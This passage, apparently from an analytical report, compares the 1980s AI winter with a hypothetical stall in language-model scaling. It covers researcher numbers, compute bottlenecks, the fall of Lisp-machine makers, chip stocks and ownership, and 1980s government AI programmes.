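The 2025 attendance figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It includes online attendees, and someone who went to three conferences appears in it three times. The 1986 figure is for a single conference, where many attendees came to buy or sell software. The true increase could therefore be well above or below nineteenfold.

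Stanford HAI also gives two broader counts that have no equivalent from the 1980s. English-language AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, counted by software from a large database that includes preprints and books as well as journal articles. The United States had 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in 2025, defined as people who have produced AI papers, datasets or models, and about 42% of them had a doctorate. The dataset for this second count excludes China. For comparison, the computing departments that awarded doctorates in the United States and Canada had about 2,550 faculty members in 1989, most of whom did not work on AI.

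The number of doctorates has grown much less than conference attendance. The 2025 figure comes from the Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee survey and is slightly too low because some departments did not respond. The 1989 figure is the highest of four that the National Academies list, and the lowest is 531. Both figures cover all of computer science. AI now accounts for a larger share of doctorates, so AI doctorates have probably more than tripled, but the supply of fully trained newcomers has still grown more slowly than conference attendance.

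The number of AI researchers has probably grown at least tenfold since the late 1980s. If so, the field could lose nine in ten of them and still be as large as it was at the height of the expert-systems boom.

### Careers after 1987

People who worked for AI companies fared worst. Investors stopped backing start-ups, and AI groups inside large companies lost resources, though some carried on under other names. Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993 and sold its assets two years later for about $535,000, according to Huxiu. Failed AI companies at the time had only patents, equipment and customer lists to sell.

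Companies that buy AI start-ups now pay mainly for the staff. In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million and hired one of its founders and most of its employees. Such prices would fall in a stall, but the practice gives researchers at a failing company a way out that few people at Symbolics had.

Universities changed slowly. The number of computer science doctorates kept rising after the Lisp-machine market collapsed, from 466 in 1987 to 625 in 1989, and only levelled out around 1994, according to the Computing Research Association. A doctorate takes five years or more, so many of these graduates had started during the boom. AAAI received 926 papers for its 1990 conference, and the organisers mentioned the "continuing growth of research activity".

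Established professors mostly stayed, but with fewer grants they could take on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers. A student who chose databases over AI in 1991 for this reason was still missing from AI departments in 2005. Nobody has measured how many people the field lost this way.

### Neural networks during the winter

Most of the researchers whose work eventually ended the slump were outside the leading AI departments. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a neural network with one layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. By the 1980s AI textbooks no longer mentioned neural networks. According to Communications of the ACM, research on them continued in psychology and engineering, often under the name "pattern recognition".

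The paper that revived neural-network research came out in Nature in 1986, the peak year of the expert-systems boom. In it, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers by back-propagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weights accordingly. Rumelhart was a psychologist. Hinton soon left Carnegie Mellon, one of the three leading American AI centres, for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence. Other groups formed in Montreal, New York and Lugano. The boom had brought these researchers little money, so they presumably lost little when it ended.

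Statistical methods survived at IBM, which hoped that speech recognition would sell mainframes. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM dropped hand-written grammar and used a large body of text to calculate how likely each word was to follow another, though the company did not call this AI. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in most research on language, and AI researchers from rival camps were adopting methods based on probability. A large part of the field changed its methods within a few years, during an AI winter.

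Neural networks took much longer. In 2012, 26 years after the Nature paper, Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a program called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest and beat every other entry by a wide margin. Researchers had improved the networks a great deal by then, but back-propagation also needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1986. AlexNet ran on graphics chips made for video games. A larger workforce in 1990 might have shortened the wait, but probably not by decades, because the computers of 1990 could not have run AlexNet.

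### What happens when research effort falls

Economists often describe research with a simple growth model:

rate of improvement = a · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is how good the methods already are, and a is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the most promising projects tend to get staff first. The exponent β describes how quickly the easy ideas run out.

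With λ = 0.5, halving research effort leaves 0.5^0.5, or about 71%, of the earlier pace. Cutting effort by three quarters leaves half, and cutting it by 90% leaves 32%. But λ is uncertain. Halving effort would leave 57% of the earlier pace if λ were 0.8, and 87% if it were 0.2.

Because of the other exponent, β, progress can slow without any cuts. If β is 1, the pace halves each time methods become twice as good. If λ is 0.5, a field would have to quadruple its effort with each such doubling to keep its pace, so a hiring freeze alone would slow it.

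In a scaling stall, further work on the existing method brings little improvement, so the length of the stall depends on how soon somebody finds a replacement. Suppose the chance of finding one in any year is proportional to S^λ, where S is the number of researchers. If λ is 0.5, halving the workforce lengthens an expected wait of ten years to about 14. The model is crude, because one good idea can matter more than the number of people searching. But it explains why even a deep cut in staff might lengthen a stall only moderately.

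### Researchers without computers

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, and a stall could deprive them of it. One way to include it in the model is to treat research effort as a combination of people, L, and computation, C, both measured as fractions of their peak:

S = (½·L^ρ + ½·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily researchers and computation can replace each other. At ρ = 0.5, researchers can make up for much of the missing computation. As ρ approaches zero, S becomes √(L·C). When neither can replace the other at all, S is the smaller of L and C. The table shows how much of the earlier pace would remain if every researcher stayed but computation fell, again with λ = 0.5.

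| How easily people replace computation | Computation halves | Falls 90% | Falls 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 85% | 66% | 55% |
| Moderately (ρ near 0) | 84% | 56% | 32% |
| Not at all | 71% | 32% | 10% |

The last column plausibly describes what happens to someone who leaves a frontier lab for a university. In the bottom row, a field that kept its whole workforce but lost 99% of its computation would progress at a tenth of its old pace.

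It is still unsettled which row is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers and computation can replace each other. In their basic version, the two could replace each other fairly easily. When they accounted for useful experiments having to grow with the largest models, each was of little use without the other. Four companies over eleven years provide too little data to decide between the two versions.

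*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to favour the lower rows. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the main innovations of the period from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost each time. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computation, so a researcher with one small computer could easily have mistaken it for a modest improvement.

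Some evidence from 2026 is more encouraging. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with about a ninetieth as many parameters, largely because its developers chose their training text more carefully. But the OLMo team was catching up with abilities that larger models already had, which is easier than finding new ones. METR also saw no bottleneck at Anthropic in October, but the company's computing power was growing quickly, so that finding is weak evidence about researchers who lose computing power.

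A stall would probably leave many chips idle, and the resulting cheap computing could ease the problem considerably. The researchers most at risk would be those whose employers had closed and who could not afford even the lower prices.

### The concentration on language models

A research workforce of hundreds of thousands of people offers less protection against another AI winter if most of them work on the method that has stopped improving. Senator found one paper with language models in its title at AAAI's 2022 conference and 264 at the 2025 conference.

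That is still only about 9% of the papers accepted in 2025, but titles miss many papers on a subject. By Senator's counts from the 1980s, AAAI put 25 papers from its 1983 and 1984 conferences in its expert systems category, and only eight of them had "expert" in the title. If titles miss the same share of papers today, more than a quarter of the 2025 papers were about language models. They might miss fewer, since authors have good reason to name a fashionable subject in their titles.

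The concentration is weaker across the whole literature. Stanford HAI labels about 34,000 of the 258,000 publications from 2024 as generative AI, which includes programs that make images as well as language models. About 21,000 concerned knowledge-based systems, which include expert systems, and 17,000 concerned evolutionary computation, in which programs improve by repeated variation and selection. A paper can have several labels. Among publications whose authors' employers were known, universities produced 68% and companies 11%. A good deal of research on other subjects would therefore continue even if language models stopped improving.

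Funding is far more concentrated. According to Huxiu, the companies building the most capable models raised $294 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with $19 billion for self-driving vehicles and $9 billion for drug discovery with AI. Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, while universities working alone built one. Gundlach's results suggest that large experiments are important, and nearly everyone able to run them works for a company that depends on language models.

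Many researchers moved to those companies from universities. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that 70% of people with AI-relevant doctorates took private-sector jobs in 2023, compared with 20% two decades earlier. Stanford HAI now disputes that experts are abandoning universities, though it once called the shift an "intensifying brain drain", because its newer figures show more new AI doctorates going to universities. In the United States and Canada, that number rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while the number going to companies rose from 280 to 288.

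That recovery may already be over. The share of all new computing PhDs from American universities who stayed in academia fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. These figures cover only first jobs, so they exclude professors who leave for a lab in mid-career.

### Whether researchers would switch

Optimists reply that researchers' skills transfer. Someone who can train a large language model knows how to prepare data, run thousands of chips together and find out why an experiment failed, and most successors to the language model would need those skills. A knowledge engineer who had spent the 1980s interviewing geologists and writing down their rules had less to offer a neural-network group.

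Some evidence suggests that people move between methods. Huxiu traced the careers of AI founders and found that 22% of those who started Chinese language-model companies had come from companies of an earlier wave, most often in computer vision. The figure was 8.5% for founders of American frontier labs, most of whom came from other frontier labs or large technology companies. Founders are unusually adventurous, so the rate among ordinary researchers could be lower. Language researchers' move to statistical methods around 1992 is better evidence because it involved a whole field.

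Labs also pay for work on alternatives. But the reinforcement learning that kept OpenAI's models improving in 2024 was only an extension of the language-model approach, and a full stall would mean that such extensions had failed too. Alternatives less closely related to language models have some backing. Yann LeCun, who worked on the Bell Labs handwriting reader, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

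Haigh is more sceptical about company research. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that IBM and Bell Labs once supported basic research much as a university would, while most of today's leading technology companies fund only work directly connected to possible products. He may underrate how ambitious the frontier labs are. But those labs fund their other research with money from language models, so a stall would threaten work on alternatives just when the labs needed it.

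Getting researchers to switch methods could matter more than keeping them all in the field. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, ten work on alternatives. A stall drives out half of the field, and 30 of the 50 who remain now work on alternatives. Three times as many people are looking for a replacement, which with λ = 0.5 speeds up the search by about 70%. If nobody switched and half of the original ten left, the remaining five would search at 71% of the earlier pace.

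Something like this happened in the second winter, when AI became more varied after researchers lost faith in the dominant approach, according to Communications of the ACM. Rodney Brooks, who championed robots that learn from acting in the world, took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997. A stall that everyone recognised quickly could therefore be shorter than one in which the labs insisted for years that the next large model would work.

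### Research done by AI

AI systems now do part of the research, including writing and correcting code, running experiments and analysing results. No expert system did this to any important extent. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that this help may already be large, although more computation and staff also contributed.

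This help would survive a stall because existing models would keep working, but it would not necessarily make staff cuts less harmful. If AI doubles what each researcher achieves, a lab that dismisses half its researchers still loses half its output. Agents that can carry out whole projects without supervision are more useful in a downturn, because they run on computing power, which might then be cheap. A lab with such agents could let staff go and still keep much of its research running.

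The agents are good at testing ideas, particularly where a computer can check the answer. Judging which ideas are worth testing is harder for them, as METR found when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Finding a successor to language-model scaling would require much of this judgment. The models' judgment would also stop improving in a stall, so a stall in 2027 would leave researchers with weaker assistants than one in 2030.

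Even so, a scientist with an unfashionable idea can now test many versions of it in the time it used to take to test one. Small groups kept working on neural networks through the last AI winter, and similar groups today would gain the most from this speed, as long as they could pay for the computation.

### Fewer students

Fewer students, both American and foreign, are starting computer science degrees in the United States. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that new enrolment in a fixed group of American and Canadian departments fell from 2024 to 2025 by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees, 10.3% for master's degrees and 15% for doctorates. The same departments lost tenure-track professors at every rank.

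The decline at bachelor's level is partly due to students choosing neighbouring subjects. The Computing Research Association found that the number of new bachelor's students across all computing fields rose by 1.2%. Stanford HAI reports that the number of people completing master's degrees in AI-related software subjects grew by 17% in 2024, but these students had enrolled earlier, so the increase is weak evidence of demand today.

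Doctorates matter most for the search for new methods, and a lack of interest does not seem to be the cause there. Applications to computing doctorates in the departments the Computing Research Association tracks rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025. These figures overstate the number of applicants, because one person can apply to several departments, but such a large rise would be unlikely if interest had collapsed. Visa problems are a likelier explanation, since four in five applications came from abroad, as are shortages of money or of professors to supervise students.

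Other countries may make up for part of the loss. Huxiu cites an analysis of authors at the NeurIPS conference in which the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46% to 34%. A replacement for language models could come from either country, and researchers in the other would soon learn of it through published work.

American universities are still awarding record numbers of computer science doctorates because the students now graduating started several years ago, before admissions fell. The Computing Research Association expects the fall in admissions to reduce the number of doctorates in the early 2030s. After 1987, the supply of new graduates kept growing for several years while AI companies failed, but if scaling stalled around 2030, the supply could be shrinking from the start of the stall.

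## Computing hardware during and after a stall

The researchers who ended the last AI winter needed faster computers as well as better ideas. Ordinary computer buyers paid for the faster computers, while the companies that made specialized AI computers collapsed. Today spending on AI pays for much of the progress in the fastest chips, so a stall could slow the development of hardware that a recovery would need. A stall would also leave behind a huge stock of chips.

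### Why AI researchers wanted their own computers

Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that around 1980, fifteen researchers at MIT's AI laboratory shared one computer with a one-megahertz processor and two megabytes of memory. Their Lisp programs strained it badly. Lisp stores both data and a program's own instructions as lists, which can grow and shrink while the program runs. A list is a chain of cells, each holding a pointer to an item and a pointer to the next cell.

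On the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, each list cell stored two 18-bit pointers in one 36-bit word, so a program could reach only 2¹⁸, or 262,144, words of memory. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues note in *Symbolics, Inc* that a large expert system might need many times more. The computer also had to check each item's data type before working on it and keep clearing away lists that the program no longer used.

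The MIT programmers Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt had a prototype of a Lisp computer by 1974. It could address more memory than the PDP-10, checked data types in hardware while it did the arithmetic, and served one person at a time. Its instructions were also compact. A short factorial program took 160 bits on Knight's 1979 machine and 576 on the PDP-10. Lisp machines had windows, a mouse and a graphical display years before most office computers did.

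### How ordinary workstations overtook Lisp machines

Other laboratories wanted the machine, and in 1980 people from MIT founded Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) to sell it. Texas Instruments and Xerox followed. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) puts the market at $200 million in 1986. Symbolics had 58% of it, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%.

By then, companies such as Sun and Apollo were selling general-purpose Unix workstations, and programmers had found ways to make Lisp run well on ordinary processors. The result was not quite as good as on a Symbolics machine, Weinreb admits, but it was good enough for most purposes. In 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun started at $14,000 and could also run many other programs.

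Symbolics could not close the gap because it sold too few machines. Suppose designing a processor costs $20 million. A company that sells 2,000 computers has to add $10,000 to the price of each to recover the cost, while a chipmaker that sells two million processors has to add $10. Sun and Apollo bought processors from high-volume chipmakers and got a faster one every year or two, while Symbolics had to pay for the design of each new generation itself.

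Demand was also weakening. Phillips writes that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. Graylin and colleagues blame this on the end of generous funding from the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme, but Weinreb thinks few customers had that money and points to DARPA's cuts instead. The table shows Graylin and colleagues' figures for Symbolics' revenue in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
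|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 101.6 | 12.6 | 114.2 |
| 1987 | 82.1 | 21.6 | 103.7 |
| 1988 | 55.6 | 25.5 | 81.1 |

Product sales fell 45% in two years. The company with most of the sales declined over several years, and Phillips puts the whole market at less than $250 million. Popular histories often say instead that a half-billion-dollar industry disappeared in a single year. LMI did fail suddenly, though, filing for bankruptcy in April 1987.

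Symbolics signed ten-year office leases in 1986 because it expected to grow, and later could not find tenants for the space it no longer needed. It laid off staff, replaced its managers and began selling its processor on boards that plugged into Macintosh and Sun computers. In *The Lisp Machine*, a draft from inside the company, Withington (1991) still called rumours of the machine's death greatly exaggerated. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. By 1999 a general-purpose DEC Alpha processor could emulate a Symbolics chip and run the company's software at about the same speed as the real chip.

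Cheaper general-purpose computers explain all four failures better than bad management does. Graylin and colleagues mainly blame management, and Weinreb agrees that much of it was bad. But Xerox closed its Lisp business in 1989 and Texas Instruments dropped its machines in 1991, though both had other income and different managers. Knight thought Symbolics would probably have struggled even if it had been well run.

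### Hardware progress that AI did not pay for

The competition that ruined Symbolics helped AI researchers. Phillips estimated in 1999 that processors ran about a thousand times faster than those at MIT when Knight began his work. Sales to offices, homes and video-game players had paid for most of that progress, and those customers kept buying computers whether or not expert systems worked.

By a common rule of thumb, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two years during this period. Over the 25 years that conference attendance took to recover, it would have grown by a factor of 2^12.5, or about 5,800. By this estimate, a group with a small, fixed budget could run experiments in 2011 that would have cost thousands of times as much in 1986. The graphics chips that made AlexNet possible were part of this progress.

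AI has since become a leading source of demand for advanced chips. Video games brought in more than half of Nvidia's revenue in its 2016 financial year, but by its 2025 financial year data-centre sales, mostly for AI, brought in 88%. Senator points out that today's AI hardware comes from some of the richest companies in the world, while small firms made Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories. Nvidia is much less likely to go bankrupt than Symbolics was, but a fall in AI spending would hit its main business.

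Chip manufacturing depends less on AI than chip design does. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, told investors that AI processors made up around 15% of its revenue in 2024 and that it expected revenue from them to double in 2025. The share has almost certainly risen since, but the same factories still make chips for phones and ordinary computers. In a stall, the companies that sell those devices would keep paying for smaller transistors. Progress would slow more in parts that few customers outside AI buy, such as the fast stacked memory in AI chips and the equipment that links thousands of chips together.

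### More spending and better chips

The performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), while the cost of their hardware doubled every year. Performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year, but performance per dollar grew only roughly 26%, so most of the growth came from higher spending. Since August 2024, record performance has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count of the largest AI data centres.

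A stall would probably end the growth in spending quickly. The amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing for longer, but that growth is slower than it was during the last AI winter, and a stall could slow it further. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical gain in the cost-effectiveness of AI chips at about 30% a year. The table shows how much more computing a fixed budget would buy after ten years at different rates.

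| Yearly gain per dollar | After ten years |
|---|---|
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 32 times |
| 30% (recent AI chips) | 14 times |
| 15% (if a stall halved the recent rate) | 4 times |

The 15% is an assumption, because leading chips have never lost their biggest customer. If it is right, a researcher ten years into a stall would have less than a third of the computing that uninterrupted progress would have provided. This shortfall matters if the successor to today's language models needs much more computation than they do, as neural networks did in 1986, but it matters much less if the computers of 2027 are already powerful enough.

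### What happens to the chips already installed

Spending less on chips does not shrink the amount of computing in use until chips wear out faster than new ones arrive. If a fraction r of the stock retires each year, then

next year's stock = (1 − r) × this year's stock + additions

If 25% of a computing hardware stock of 1 retires each year, 0.75 remains before additions. If companies add 1 that year, the stock rises to 1.75. If they cut additions by 75%, to 0.25, it stays at 1. The next table continues the example.

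| Additions each year | Stock after one year | After five years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cut) | 1.75 | 3.29 | 4 |
| 0.5 (cut by half) | 1.25 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 0.25 (cut by 75%) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 (cut by 90%) | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| None | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0 |

These are cuts in computing capacity. Spending could fall somewhat further with the same result, since each dollar buys more computing every year.

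Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so companies added at least twice as much as they had at the start of the year. If a quarter of the existing stock is retired each year, the 2025 additions made up three quarters of the stock at the end of that year. At the same retirement rate, the stock would still grow by half in 2026 if companies added the same amount again. If they cut additions by 75% and kept them at that level, the stock would shrink by 6% in 2026 and eventually settle a quarter below its level at the end of 2025.

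That decline would be mild compared with the cut that caused it, and it would start late because chips are already on order.

### How long chips last

A retirement rate of 25% implies that the average chip lasts four years. Some of the retired chips would have broken. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 8% of the chips would have a serious fault in a year, and some of those would work again after a restart or repair.

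Because the stock of chips has grown so fast, most of it is new. If computing capacity had tripled every year, two thirds of it would come from chips less than a year old. If each chip lasted exactly five years and nobody bought more, 89% of the capacity would remain after three years, 67% after four, and none after five. Real chips fail at different ages, so the drop would be more gradual. Researchers would still have plenty of hardware early in a stall, but they could face a shortage if the stall lasted much more than five years.

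Owners often replace working chips because newer ones are better. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), Nvidia's H100 had already fallen below 10% of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, little more than three years after its launch. Buyers of new chips move on quickly, but they don't necessarily scrap the old ones. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that opened in 2024, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of chip time had risen by about 30% that year. Older chips clearly stay in use during a shortage, but they may not in a glut.

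### When old chips are worth running

In a glut, an owner would keep a chip running as long as the rent covered electricity, repairs and staff. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centres, with chips whose combined peak speed at low-precision arithmetic equalled that of 1.74 million H100s. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each would cost about 9 cents an hour.

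When a chip rents for $2 an hour, electricity takes about 9 cents of that, or less than 5%. If the rent fell by 90%, to 20 cents, 11 cents would still be left for everything else. The owner would lose most of the money spent on the chip, but would lose even more by switching it off. A chip that used twice the electricity would have only 2 cents left at that rent, so owners would switch off the least efficient chips first.

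Electricity is a stronger reason to replace chips when the industry is growing than in a stall. A data centre with a fixed grid connection can do more work if it swaps old chips for more efficient ones. In a stall with spare power and unused buildings, the owner would have little reason to buy replacements. Slower progress in new chips would also keep old ones competitive for longer, so the chips already installed would make up for some of the lost progress. In 1990, by contrast, few people had a use for a second-hand Lisp machine because a new workstation was cheaper and could do more.

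Cheap processor rental could help small research groups a great deal. At $2 an hour, $100,000 rents one processor for 50,000 hours, enough for about a quarter of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020. At 20 cents an hour, the same money would cover enough computation to train GPT-3 twice. These estimates assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per processor and exclude the cost of data, staff and failed attempts. Still, a university group could test ideas at a scale that only a few companies could afford in 2020.

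### Whether the chips suit other methods

AI chips are fast at multiplying large tables of numbers at low precision. Most neural networks need this, including language models, image generators and the "world models" that some critics of language models prefer. Epoch AI estimated that the five leading labs used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. It lists recommendation systems, biology and robotics among the likely uses of the rest. If language models stopped improving, a large share of the chips would therefore have other uses, and any successor based on neural networks could run on them from the start.

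Other methods would gain less. A program that searches through logical proofs or writes and tests small programs makes many branching decisions, which ordinary processors handle better. Some physical simulations need 64-bit precision, and Nvidia's B300 is far slower at this than the older H100 because Nvidia used the chip's space for low-precision arithmetic. Google's and Amazon's AI chips are more specialised than Nvidia's.

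A glut of cheap AI chips could slow the search for a replacement for the stalled method if researchers chose ideas because they ran well on those chips, since such ideas would tend to resemble that method. But researchers could still buy ordinary processors, and AI agents running on the cheap chips might write and check the code for very different methods.

### The optical fibre left over after 2000

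People who expect cheap computing after a crash often cite the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the late 1990s. Many of those companies went bankrupt, and much of the fibre stayed unused for years. Other companies bought it cheaply and used it as internet traffic grew. Fibre can last for decades, and replacing the equipment at each end lets the same strand carry far more data.

Nobody can upgrade an old chip this way. A ten-year wait for new demand did little harm to fibre, but a wait that long would outlast nearly all the AI chips in use today. The buildings, cooling systems and grid connections are more like fibre, since a company could use them for new chips when demand returned. A recovery after ten years would therefore be cheaper than starting again, but it would still require buying new chips.

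### Who owns the computers and who uses them

A large stock of chips would not help researchers who couldn't use it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, for the main owners listed in its *AI Chip Owners*.

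| Lab | Computing used | Mostly belonged to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | SpaceX |

These estimates are uncertain, and the figure for Google DeepMind could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Together the five labs used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation.

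If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped renting, the chips would go back to their owners. Google could use them for search and advertising, and Amazon could afford to leave some switched off to avoid undercutting its own prices. A smaller company with loans to repay would have to accept almost any rent above its running costs. How cheap computing became would therefore depend partly on how many of the idle chips belonged to companies under financial pressure.

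Public laboratories own too little computing hardware to replace the companies. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that the private sector's share of AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In May 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public AI supercomputer, had less than a quarter of the performance of the largest private one. During the last AI winter, a university could buy a workstation much like those that companies used. In a stall today, most university researchers would have to rent computing capacity with grant money.

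Computing is also unevenly spread between countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total, including smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's largest sites are small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of the biggest, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, has a working capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the campus could use from the number and size of its cooling units in satellite images, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

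The Huawei chips also need more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power for the site's computers alone at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly twice OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

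A worldwide stall would therefore leave most of the surplus chips outside China, and Chinese companies could not legally buy many of them while American export controls remained in force. They could still rent some of that computing in other countries. If the cheap chips allowed somebody to find a new method, that person would more likely be working in the United States, even though China now has a larger share of the top AI researchers.

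## Government interest then and now

Government interest is the weakest of the supposed differences from the earlier winters. Controls on chip exports show how much the American and Chinese governments care about AI, but they do not show that either government would keep paying for it through a stall. Rivalry between states also motivated much of the government funding behind the 1980s boom, and the winter came anyway. Haigh describes that boom in Communications of the ACM as a government-funded bubble, in which fear of Japan led to public spending, as fear of the Soviet Union had before.

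### Four programmes of the 1980s

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The ministry wanted computers that would use many processors in parallel to solve problems by logical inference. A typical workstation could make about 100,000 inferences a second, and MITI aimed for between 100 million and a billion within ten years.

Other governments soon responded. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a pioneer of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television sets and motorcycles. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. British officials visited Japan in October 1981, considered joining the Japanese project, and decided to start their own. The European Community started ESPRIT, which required companies from different member countries to work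 together.

| Programme | Years | Budget | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | 54 billion yen | Parallel computers for logical inference |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion | Chips, parallel computers, AI, military applications |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1984–1990 | £350 million, partly from industry | Chips, software engineering, expert systems, user interfaces |
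| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–1988 | About 1.5 billion ECU, half from industry | Chips, software, office and factory automation |

(The ECU was the accounting unit that preceded the euro.) AI was one of several subjects in three of these programmes, so officials could shift money away from it without closing anything.

The Fifth Generation project ran for its full ten years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives its budget as the equivalent of $417 million. The project's engineers built several working parallel machines, but the machines had no market because ordinary workstations kept getting faster. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the outside reviewer Bibel (1992) judged that its economic impact so far was close to zero, though he thought this was the wrong test for basic research. The New York Times'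 *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) reported a less visible benefit, the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers.

MITI then moved on to a new programme, Real World Computing, which included work on neural networks. Britain let Alvey end in 1990 without a successor of similar size, while ESPRIT continued through further phases until 1998.

### What DARPA promised Congress

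*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of the American programme. DARPA commissioned the history and later withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman found some of their best documents in former employees' attics and basements.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve chips, parallel computers and AI software together and see what uses emerged. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was sure that Congress would not pay for this unless it came with products. DARPA's October 1983 plan therefore promised a product for each service: a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and software to help naval commanders plan battles.

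The vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. By the plan's estimate, this required an expert system that could apply 7,000 rules a second, when existing ones applied 50 to 100. The vehicle's vision system would need at least 250 times the speed of ordinary computers of the day.

Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong track. Cooper used the Japanese threat anyway, and later admitted that he and his colleagues had "trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies". The tactic worked so well that a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told him to spend more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year. President Reagan signed the appropriation in December 1983.

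Some experts objected to the promises. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, sat on a Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed the programme. He doubted that AI was ready and feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems nobody could yet solve. The panel still endorsed the programme.

### Why DARPA dropped the vehicle

In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle. At its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a kilometre of road at about 3.5 kilometres an hour. In November 1987 it reached 20 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic rubbish bins. Its average speed was 14 kilometres an hour, above the 10 that year's test required.

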